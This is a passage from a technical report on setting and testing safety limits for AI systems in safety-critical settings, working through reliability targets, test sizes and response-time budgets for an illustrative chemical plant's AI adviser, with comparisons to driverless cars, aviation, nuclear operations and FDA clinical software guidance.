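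Kusano and colleagues describe a much larger set of tests, with more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and the other road user involved. Its acceptance criterion required the software to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and serious-injury events. Waymo applied the same rule to the combined results for all vehicles and to the combined results for all pedestrians and cyclists. In the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, it gave the model faster reactions. The software met the criterion. Grouping the results was a good decision because it prevents an excellent record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists.

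These tests cover only emergencies that other people start, and separate tests cover sensor failures. Waymo also didn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate.

The comparison is also limited because the attentive-driver model takes over only once the emergency has begun, at whatever speed Waymo's software was already driving. In one reconstructed crash, the real driver had been going slightly below the speed limit. The model started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and ended up with a higher injury risk than in the original crash. Driving before the emergency matters a great deal. In the wider set of 36 crashes that Scanlon and colleagues considered avoidable, Waymo's ordinary driving prevented 20 without any emergency manoeuvre. The comparison therefore supports a claim about how the software reacts, but not the broader claim that it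 drives better than a careful human, who might have slowed down earlier.

### One adviser, two limits

For the illustrative plant, the company has decided to tolerate one severe release in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. It now needs a limit on the joint failure probability, the chance that the operator and AI together fail to act correctly on one demand. A demand is one of the plant's two dangerous events each year.

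A severe release requires a dangerous event, a joint failure by the operator and the adviser, and a failure of the trip. The yearly rate of releases is therefore:

dangerous events per year × joint failure probability × probability that the trip fails

Setting this equal to the tolerable rate gives the limit:

0.0001 / (2 × 0.001) = 0.05

The operator and the adviser may together fail in at most one in 20 dangerous events. At that rate the trip must act about once every ten years, and because it fails once in 1,000 demands, a release occurs about once every 10,000 years.

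Now suppose that an otherwise identical plant has no trip. Every joint failure then leads to a release, and the limit becomes:

0.0001 / 2 = 0.00005

That is one failure in 20,000 dangerous events. The adviser, the operator and the tolerable harm are the same, but the limit is a thousand times stricter, and it is far harder to demonstrate that the adviser meets it. A supplier who sells the adviser to both plants can't give one reliability figure that is right for both.

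The site should write the calculation's assumptions next to the result. The calculation allots the whole tolerable rate to these events, so if the plant has other routes to a severe release, the adviser's share must be smaller. It also assumes that the trip fails independently of the operator and adviser. If a shared sensor made the trip fail once in 100 demands when both had failed, the limit would drop from 0.05 to 0.005.

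The limit of 0.05 applies to the operator and adviser together, so it does not mean that the adviser may be wrong one time in 20. An operator who catches most bad advice could meet the limit with a weaker adviser, while one who follows all advice could fail with a better one.

### How a bad definition spoils the limit

A vague definition of the function can make a useless adviser look acceptable. If the contract covers "abnormal events" in general, the supplier may report performance over all 50 events in a year. An adviser could be right in the 48 harmless events and wrong in both dangerous ones, like the melanoma app that found no cancers. Its 96% accuracy would look like a failure rate of 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.05.

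An inflated baseline overstates how often people fail without the adviser. Suppose the plant's managers take their baseline from simulator exercises that trainers made deliberately hard, in which operators fail one time in five. If operators using the adviser fail in one in ten real dangerous events, the managers could claim that it has halved human error. But that rate is still twice the limit, and the operators may have failed less often than that without it. A fair comparison uses the same events and the same staff, with and without the adviser.

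Leaving out a hazard is the most serious mistake, because the calculation still looks complete. The derivation above counts only events that were already dangerous, but the adviser also gives advice in the 48 harmless events each year, where a wrong procedure might create a danger. If the operator follows bad advice in one of the 480 harmless events over ten years, and only the trip is left to prevent a release, that error uses up the plant's entire allowance of one demand on the trip every ten years.

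Even a careful developer will miss hazards. Before its cars drove with no one at the wheel in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over. According to Kusano and colleagues, 106 of them, about a quarter, matched none of the company's existing scenarios. The largest group involved an ordinary hazard, vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo found these gaps by checking its list against what happened on the road. The plant can do the same with its records of past abnormal events, starting with any that could not have been predicted from its hazard log.

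## Reliability: deriving a target and finding out whether it can be shown

The illustrative plant's limit of 0.05 and the limit of 0.00005 for the otherwise identical plant with no trip both follow from the plants' hazards. Both are reasonable targets, but it is a separate question whether anyone can show that an operator and an adviser meet them.

### The zero-failure test

The plant has only two dangerous events a year, so it has to stage them in a simulator rather than wait for real ones. In the simplest acceptance test, the operator and the adviser must handle every staged event without failure. If their true probability of failure on each event is p, and the events are independent, they will pass a test of n events with probability (1 − p)^n.

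Suppose they do get through. A high value of p is now hard to believe, because a clean record would have been a fluke. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound on the failure probability.

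A limit of 0.05 therefore requires 59 clean runs, which take about 15 hours at 15 minutes each. A limit of 0.00005 requires about 60,000 clean runs, or 15,000 hours, which is more than seven years of full-time exercises. Someone would also have to write 60,000 different, realistic emergency scenarios.

The 59-run test protects the plant from a bad system, but it often rejects a good one. An operator and adviser who fail 1% of the time, a fifth of the limit, pass only 55% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, they would have to fail no more than about once in 560 events. The plant can reduce this problem by running a longer test that allows a few failures. In every test in this table, a pair exactly at the limit of 0.05 has no more than a 5% chance of passing.

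| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

The plant must choose a row before testing starts. If a supplier can retry with 59 new events after each failed attempt, a pair exactly at the limit has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Limits that no test can reach

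Even 60,000 runs is small by aviation's standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

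Developers usually fix the faults they find, but reaching the target this way could take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

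*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can give much confidence that it hasn't.

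They also calculate that, for someone who knows nothing else about the system, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand hours without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

Strict requirements can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That seems a fair limit to set for a safety-critical system. The software may meet it, but testing can't show that it does.

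These results also do not rule out measuring reliability where the target is modest. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 days. The plant's adviser also faces few demands, but each test takes 15 minutes and needs an operator. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, its strictest level, but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

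### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

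Real fleets have grown much larger than that. By September 2025, Waymo had reported about 127 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only a rate above 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for human drivers. A large fleet can pass 275 million miles within a few years, but that is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, so it matters greatly whether the company counts deaths in crashes that other drivers caused.

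The mileage is much more informative about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are far more common. If a fleet has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, that is good evidence of a real benefit. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which may have different causes. The total also includes miles driven by many versions of the software. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since most updates presumably change little, but there is no agreed way to decide how many earlier miles still count.

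### When the test doesn't match the job

All these difficulties also apply to ordinary software, but some are worse for learned systems. As Pai explains, a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Its failures look random only because nobody knows which input will come next. Its failure probability therefore depends on how often the inputs it gets wrong occur in use, and a test can estimate that probability only if inputs occur about as often in the test as they do in use.

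Burton (2022) states in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in complex applications such as automated driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. Goldman and Tsotsos compare image test sets to opinion polls that fill quotas, because developers choose the categories, such as cats and dogs, then fill each one with pictures that are easy to find. When researchers followed the original procedure to build new test sets for two famous image benchmarks, existing models did much worse on them.

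Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that tests on held-back images have little statistical foundation, and would rather examine how a model reaches its decisions. This seems too pessimistic for a plant, where engineers can list most of the ways a unit goes wrong. But a gap in even a short list can let an unsafe system pass. Suppose that the operator and adviser together fail in 1% of ordinary dangerous events and 50% of events with two simultaneous faults, and that double faults make up a tenth of real dangerous events. Their true failure rate is 5.9%, over the limit. The pair has about a 3% chance of passing the 59-run test if the trainers include double faults in the right proportion, and a 55% chance if they leave them out.

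Repeating scenarios creates a similar problem. Twelve emergencies run five times each make 60 runs, which would be enough to support the limit of 0.05 if the runs were independent. But if the same emergency always produces the same result, the plant has only 12 independent results, and 12 results without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.22.

### Passing the target down to the model

A supplier often wants a target for the model alone, which is easier to test than the whole system. Pai's model target for the runway-sign camera, for example, is 90% recall, or a 10% miss rate. If misses in the 12 images are independent, the model's miss rate per image could be as high as 12.4% and the system would still miss no more than two signs in ten thousand. The target therefore leaves a margin of 2.4 percentage points. Pai calculates that the developer needs at least 26,393 independent images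 to measure the miss rate to within half that margin.

This result is quite sensitive to the approximation used. An earlier analysis of the same braking system used a different one, which allowed the model to miss the sign in 19% of images and required five detections for confirmation instead of six. By Pai's formula, a system built to those requirements would miss about four signs in ten thousand, twice the allowance. Pai's own requirements leave out false alarms, which Pai acknowledges makes them too optimistic.

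The larger problem is that successive frames of the same scene aren't independent. Pai accepts this and uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, not to verify them. The distinction matters because a model can pass the per-image requirement and still miss too many signs. Suppose a model detects the sign in 91% of images on ordinary approaches, but on one approach in a thousand low sun hides the sign in all 12 images. Its average is still above 90%, but it misses about one sign in a thousand, five times the allowance.

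The developer therefore has to test whole approaches as well as images. Showing a miss rate of two in ten thousand takes about 15,000 approaches without a miss. A per-image target helps reject poor models early, but it doesn't replace the test on whole approaches.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how conditions outside the test change how well the model has to perform. In its invented example, a car's software may overlook a stop sign without warning at most twice in a thousand times. The example first allows for use outside the conditions the developer tested, such as driving into another country or meeting a newly designed sign, and assumes that this happens five times in ten thousand and that the model then always fails. It next adds a monitor that catches some of the model's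 misses and a location check that detects when the car has left the country. The last column also assumes that one test image in a thousand has the wrong label.

| What the calculation includes | Highest miss rate the test may support | The same, with labelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor for the model's misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
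| A location check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Each row adds to the one above. Wrong labels worsen the result by more than the monitor improves it, so a developer with limited money might do better to check the labels first. The monitor's benefit also depends on how well the developer can measure it. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%. But Kläs and colleagues chose a very high confidence level, at which they can count on only 30%.

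Kläs and colleagues are sceptical about putting a figure on more general monitors, which try to recognise any unfamiliar input. A developer can measure how often such a monitor raises a false alarm, but can't collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They recommend using these monitors anyway, but leaving their benefit out of the calculation. This is sensible, because the monitors can help even if nobody knows by how much.

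The share of unfamiliar inputs also tends to grow over time. At the plant, a new raw material or a replaced pump could produce readings unlike any the adviser has processed before. A test result therefore becomes less reliable as the plant changes, even if the adviser stays the same.

### What counts as a failure

All these calculations assume that people can tell a failure from a success. This is sometimes difficult with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised measured accuracy significantly, even though the agents themselves hadn't improved. At a plant, experienced engineers may disagree about the right procedure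 for the same alarm, and they should settle this before the test rather than after seeing the adviser's answer.

Even an accurate failure rate can hide differences that matter to an operator. An adviser that always fails on the same 5% of events is easier to manage than one that might fail on any event, because the plant can tell operators when to ignore it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures between them:

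- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when someone repeats the task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety is how often it breaks its constraints and how much harm follows.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran every task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Many coped well with technical faults but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Recent models were better at judging their overall chance of success, but not always better at telling which answers were wrong.

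These were office and customer-service tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a chemical plant. But they show that a supplier can't use rising accuracy as proof of rising reliability. An agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect score for consistent results, so plant operators should never accept a system on consistency alone. The researchers leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

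### Using what is already known

A plant that already has good reason to trust a system may need fewer tests. Bayesian statistics can combine that earlier trust with the test results, but it is easy to choose a starting belief that produces the desired result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim about a system without being certain of it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which developed from work of this kind, uses only what the expert is willing to state and assumes the worst about everything else.

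Suppose the plant's engineers are 90% confident, before any testing, that the joint failure probability is at most 0.01. The worst case consistent with this is a 90% chance that it is exactly 0.01 and a 10% chance that it is just over the limit of 0.05. After n clean runs, the odds that the pair is over the limit are:

(0.1 × 0.95^n) / (0.9 × 0.99^n)

After 19 clean runs, the probability of being over the limit falls below 5%, so the engineers' earlier confidence has replaced 40 of the 59 runs.

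That confidence needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded all n times it has been used. To someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence takes eight successes in a row. For the plant, that would mean eight similar advisers that had all achieved a joint failure probability of 0.01. Few suppliers could show this, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

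The method helps much less at the plant without a trip. Even if its engineers were 90% confident of a failure probability of one in 100,000, they would need almost 19,000 clean runs. Small doubts also matter far more there. A 1% chance that the adviser has a fault that makes the pair fail every time contributes 0.01 by itself to the probability of failure on the next demand, 200 times the limit.

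### Protection that fails separately

The illustrative plant can accept a joint failure probability as high as 0.05 only because it has the trip. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the same approach for learned components in general. If a separate monitor meets the required SIL, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related. IEC 61508 requires the two to be sufficiently independent. Engineers must therefore look for common causes that could disable both, and for ways a failure in one could spread to the other.

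Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest using three or more learned components that differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. This should help, but probably less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. For example, two image-recognition models with different designs may both make more errors in fog.

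A small amount of dependence can do a lot of damage. Suppose that the operator and adviser fail in one in 20 dangerous events, as the limit allows, and that 1% of those failures also disable the trip. The adviser might mistake a real rise in pressure for a faulty sensor, for example, and the operator might switch off the trip on its advice. In the other 99% of failures, the trip still fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that it fails when the plant needs it is now:

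0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

That is eleven times the original 0.001, so the plant would have a severe release about once in 900 years instead of once in 10,000. To restore the tolerable rate, the company would have to lower the limit on the joint failure probability from 0.05 to about 0.0045, which requires roughly 660 clean runs instead of 59.

The plant can't establish the 1% by counting failures either. To show that fewer than one joint failure in a hundred disables the trip, it would have to observe about 300 joint failures in which the trip worked every time. At one joint failure every ten years, that would take 3,000 years. Butler and Finelli similarly warn that two programs that fail together once in ten million hours could run for a century without a joint failure, and their developers might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

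The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical hardware faults if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated. The plant can apply the same principle by giving the trip its own sensor and wiring, keeping the adviser off the trip's network, and forbidding operators to switch the trip off on the adviser's recommendation. These measures don't prove that the 1% is zero, but an inspector can check each of them in an afternoon.

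### Which conditions fail, and when

Of the four conditions for a justified threshold, reliability targets most often fail the one requiring practicable evidence. One simulator running 15-minute exercises for 2,000 hours a year can complete 8,000 runs in that year. If there are no failures, the runs support a limit of about one failure in 2,700 demands. The illustrative plant with a trip needs far fewer runs than this, while the plant without one needs seven times as many. No realistic test could show that a continuously operating system meets an aviation-style target.

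The link to harm holds as long as the site counts only failures during dangerous events. The value is not justified if the company has only guessed that the trip is independent.

The limit may not suit another site, and the test result may not apply there because the mix of emergencies may differ. A second site therefore has to recalculate the limit and check that the first site's test scenarios resemble its own emergencies.

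If an operator can't show that a plant meets its limit, more testing is rarely the best use of money. Adding an independent trip would relax the limit, and engineers already know how to test such trips.

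## Response time: working back from the time the hazard allows

An operator who starts the right procedure too late has failed on that demand, as has one who starts the wrong procedure. Late responses therefore count towards the joint failure probability, and the plant needs a limit on how long the operator and the adviser may take. Suppliers usually quote latency, the time their software takes to answer a request, but nobody can judge that figure without knowing how much time the hazard allows. In two seconds, a car at 60 miles per hour travels more than 50 metres, while a chemical plant with 15 minutes to respond uses about 0.2% of its time.

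Some evaluation methods fix a limit anyway. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for clinical AI before hospitals use it. One test requires the software to process a batch of patients in an average of 500 milliseconds or less, a figure based on how quickly an interactive dashboard should refresh. *RISED* presents this limit as a starting value that users should adjust. A hospital that kept it could reject a system for taking two seconds to warn of a condition that develops over hours, and accept one whose warnings go unread for half an hour.

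### From onset to safe state

The available time starts running when something goes wrong, usually before anyone knows about it. Suppose a valve at the illustrative plant sticks and the pressure begins to rise. A sensor has to register the rise, and the adviser has to work out the cause and display a recommendation on the operator's screen. The operator then reads it, checks it against the instruments, decides whether to follow it and carries out the procedure. Even then the plant may not be safe, because the pressure can keep rising for a while after the operator cuts the feed.

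*SoK* proposes a criterion for critical infrastructure, "detection-to-containment latency", that covers nearly all of this chain. Despite its name, it is measured from when the incident or the AI's unsafe behaviour begins. A very fast detector can fail this criterion if it raises too many false alarms or leaves operators unsure what to do.

*SoK* gives no figure for response time, which is sensible for a criterion that has to cover power grids, hospitals and banks. Its endpoint is more doubtful, because the measured time may end when control passes to someone else. An operator who has just taken over a plant with rising pressure still has to bring that pressure under control, so the response time should run until the plant's instruments show that this has happened.

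### The time available

Process engineers start from the process safety time, which is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. This is the IEC 61508 definition, as given in *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. A note adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. The site should therefore use the fastest credible rise in pressure, which may be much faster than the typical one.

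No single safeguard gets all of this time. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides it at the point where the automatic trip activates, and only the time after that point is available to the trip. At the illustrative plant, the operator's 15 minutes end when the trip activates. A release would come somewhat later, but the operator can't use that remaining time because the trip needs it to shut the unit down.

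Car engineers have a similar concept, the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. For a steering fault, this interval can be well under a second.

Industries use very different time limits. The nuclear entry below comes from NUREG-1852, a 2007 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report on what operators do by hand after a fire.

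| Situation | Time | What has to happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault on equipment connected to Britain's 400-kilovolt grid | 80 milliseconds | Protection relays detect the fault and circuit breakers cut it off |
| An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend | 5 seconds | The pilot starts to respond |
| A car with automated lane keeping asks the driver to take over | At least 10 seconds | The driver takes control, or the car begins to stop itself |
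| Control-room alarm at the illustrative plant | 15 minutes | The operator finds the cause and corrects it |
| Nuclear operators working by hand after a fire | No fixed limit; the NRC's examples run from tens of minutes to several hours | The operators bring the reactor to a stable shutdown |

These figures are not directly comparable, because each measures the time between different events. The car can also act sooner than ten seconds if it has a severe failure. But the time available affects what a person can contribute. No one relies on a person to clear an electrical fault in 80 milliseconds. A pilot has time to obey a collision warning but hardly any to investigate it, so airlines train pilots to follow it promptly. An operator can check advice properly only if the hazard allows minutes rather than seconds.

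### A budget for the adviser

The plant can now work out how long the adviser may take, using the same illustrative case. Detection takes 1 minute. In simulator exercises, operators read the recommendation, check it and decide within 6 minutes in 95% of cases. Carrying out the procedure and waiting for the process to respond takes 4 minutes, and the company wants a margin of 2 minutes. The adviser gets what remains:

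15 − 1 − 6 − 4 − 2 = 2 minutes

This limit covers the time from the alarm to a complete recommendation on the screen, including fetching sensor readings and any wait behind other requests. The supplier can offer a slower model as long as it meets the limit. A model that answers in 90 seconds is acceptable, and if it makes fewer mistakes than one that answers in five seconds, the plant should probably choose it.

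If the adviser hasn't produced a recommendation within two minutes, it should display a notice that it has none and leave the operator to diagnose the problem unaided. The operator then has eight minutes, including the margin, before the procedure has to start. A late recommendation might interrupt an operator who is already halfway through a different procedure.

Now suppose that another reaction at the plant runs away faster and allows only 8 minutes:

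8 − 1 − 6 − 4 − 2 = −5 minutes

Even if the adviser answered instantly, the plant would be five minutes short, and giving up the whole margin would only reduce the shortfall to three minutes. No response time is short enough to be acceptable here, so a faster computer won't help.

The company must therefore automate the function or drop it. Automation removes the six minutes of reading and deciding, but it also removes the operator's chance to catch a mistake, so the automatic system needs to be much more reliable than an adviser. A conventional interlock that cuts the feed at a fixed pressure is often a better choice than an AI with control of the valve. If the company drops the function, it should hide the adviser's recommendations during these events, since operators may follow advice they have no time to check. Telling operators to check less might also save time, but it would effectively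 let the adviser act alone.

### How much margin is enough

NUREG-1852 deals with a similar problem. Some American nuclear plants wanted to rely on operators to work equipment by hand after a fire, instead of on barriers or distance between duplicate safety systems. The NRC asks that the action be feasible, meaning a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable, meaning different crews can do so under the varied conditions of a real fire.

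To show feasibility, the plant must show that the time available exceeds the time operators need to diagnose the problem and act. Its estimate of the time available allows for uncertainties such as how fast the fire spreads. It supports its estimate of the time needed with a timed demonstration by an established crew.

A demonstration is usually easier than the real event, so operators need extra time to act reliably. In a real fire, an operator might meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke, or have to put on breathing apparatus. Some crews are also slower than others. The plant can start from a cautious estimate of the time required or add time for each of these delays. Operators should also have enough time to recover from a first mistake.

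NUREG-1852 does not fix the size of the margin. An appendix describes earlier work, done for a rule the NRC later abandoned, that suggested the time available should be twice the demonstrated time. The NRC includes this work to show how analysts might think about uncertainty, and says they need not always use a factor of two. It expects a simple justification when operators have several hours for a straightforward action. When they have at most tens of minutes for a complicated action, it accepts that its pass-or-fail method may be unable to justify the action.

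Engineers who design automatic interlocks sometimes use the same factor of two. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* gives a rule of thumb that an interlock should finish within half of its allotted process safety time, because that time is uncertain. The rule is a reasonable starting point but not strong evidence for the factor.

The illustrative plant has budgeted 13 minutes of work and 2 minutes of margin (about 15%), far less than the 26 minutes in total that a factor of two would require. That doesn't rule out the adviser, because the NRC's factor allowed for differences between crews, and the plant's six minutes already allows for most slow operators, so doubling it would partly count them twice. But the two minutes still have to cover delays that the simulator leaves out, such as a second alarm, a phone call or a valve that someone has to close by hand. The plant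 should list and time these delays, and if they total more than two minutes, the adviser's share of the time has to be reduced.

Equipment can also use up the margin gradually. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, explains that some parts slow down as they age, especially valves and temperature probes that collect deposits, and advises designers to choose a response time that will still fit within the process safety time at the end of the equipment's service. If a valve takes a minute longer to close after five years than it did when new, the plant has lost half its margin even though the adviser has not changed.

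The plant also needs good evidence for its timings because it relies heavily on the operator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that relies on the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function if it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. Above that, the alarm is classed as a safety instrumented system, alongside automatic trips. The plant's limit of one joint failure in 20 dangerous events corresponds to a factor of 20, so an alarm used to meet that limit would fall into the more demanding class.

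### Why averages mislead

The mean response time can be within the limit even when some answers are slow enough to cause harm. Suppose an adviser answers 95% of requests in 20 seconds and the other 5% in eight minutes. Its mean is 43 seconds, well within the two-minute limit. But when an answer takes eight minutes, even an operator who needs only three minutes to decide will finish a minute too late.

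A limit on the 95th percentile would pass this adviser too, since 95% of its answers arrive on time. If the operator waits for every answer, the late 5% use up the plant's entire joint failure limit of 0.05, even if no one makes a wrong decision. The plant could instead require 99% of answers within two minutes, which would leave four-fifths of that limit for other errors. The plant also has to check the operator's six minutes, because one operator in 20 takes longer. The margin only helps those who decide within eight minutes, so the plant has to find out how many do not.

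Human response times can mislead in the same way. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a timeline that allows for the delay before operators receive a cue, the time they take to diagnose the problem and the time they take to act. The timeline includes the median response time, but half of all responses take longer than the median, so analysts also need to know how widely response times vary.

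Slow answers also tend to come together. In an upset, dozens of alarms may sound within minutes, and each may send the adviser a request while several people type questions of their own. A simple queueing model shows how quickly delays grow. It assumes that the adviser handles one request at a time and that arrivals and processing times vary randomly. If it can process μ requests per minute and λ arrive, the chance that an answer takes longer than t minutes is:

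e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For an adviser that can process two requests per minute, the model gives these illustrative results:

| | Requests per minute | Mean time to answer | Answers later than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift | 0.2 | 33 seconds | 3% |
| Plant upset | 1.5 | 2 minutes | 37% |

If 99 in 100 requests come on quiet shifts, about 3% of the year's answers are late. The adviser would meet a 95th-percentile limit over the year and still be late for more than a third of the requests that arrive during upsets.

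*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that would help control-room staff at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, diagnose faults in a detector. The target is a 95th percentile response time "below a few seconds" for typical use by one person. Mermer and colleagues plan to record the load on the system with every response time, which is a very good idea, but the target excludes the busy periods when a control room most needs an answer. They also plan to compare how many minutes staff take to diagnose faults with and without the assistant, which is closer to what a safety limit should measure.

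A flood of alarms slows the operator as well. If the adviser and the operator each exceed their allowance in 5% of events, independently of each other, both are late in one event in 400. If the same alarm floods delay both, they are late together in one event in 20. The plant should therefore run its timed exercises with realistic floods of alarms and requests. The 59 simulator runs that test reliability can also test timing if the plant counts every late response as a failure.

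### Time to check the advice

At an illustrative 200 words per minute, a 400-word explanation takes two minutes to read, which is the plant's whole margin. A good explanation may save some of that time by showing the operator where to look, but the plant has to measure the saving with the actual display. If the supplier later adds a paragraph to each recommendation, the plant cannot rely on the six-minute figure until it has timed operators again.

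In the US, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. Criterion 4 is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for the review.

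In one example from the guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA's oversight. Similarly, FDA treats software that recommends care for long-term back pain more leniently than software for acute back pain after an injury.

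FDA does not ban urgent advice, but it declines to treat the clinician's review as a substitute for its own oversight, which is right if the clinician has no time to do the review. However, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved the time limitation from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but still did not say when a decision counts as time-critical. A prediction about the next 24 hours may leave a doctor an hour to check it or almost no time, depending on the patient and the ward. A hospital could set its own cutoff by comparing the time clinicians need for a proper check with the time the patient's condition allows.

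The guidance also suggests a way to shorten what people have to read in an emergency. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain how the developer built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output for each patient should include relevant facts about that patient, such as which data are missing or unexpected. FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

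The plant can divide its explanations in the same way. Operators can learn during training how the supplier tested the adviser and which faults it tends to confuse. During an alarm, the screen then needs to show only what is specific to that event, such as the readings behind the recommendation and any sensor that has stopped reporting.

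## Explanation quality: what can be tested and what a score leaves out

Showing the operator the readings behind a recommendation is one simple kind of explanation. The adviser at the illustrative plant could offer several others:

| Kind of explanation | What the operator might see when the adviser names a blocked valve |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Pressure added 0.40 to the score for "blocked valve", flow added 0.25, and temperature subtracted 0.05 |
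| Examples | Three past events with similar readings, and what caused each |
| Rule | High pressure with low flow means a blocked valve |
| Stated uncertainty | Blocked valve 70%, faulty gauge 20%, something else 10% |
| Text from a language model | A paragraph on why the readings fit a blocked valve |

Feature attributions give each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP and LIME are two especially common methods. SHAP adds an input to every possible combination of the other inputs and averages the change in the output. LIME varies the inputs slightly around one case and fits a simple model to the results.

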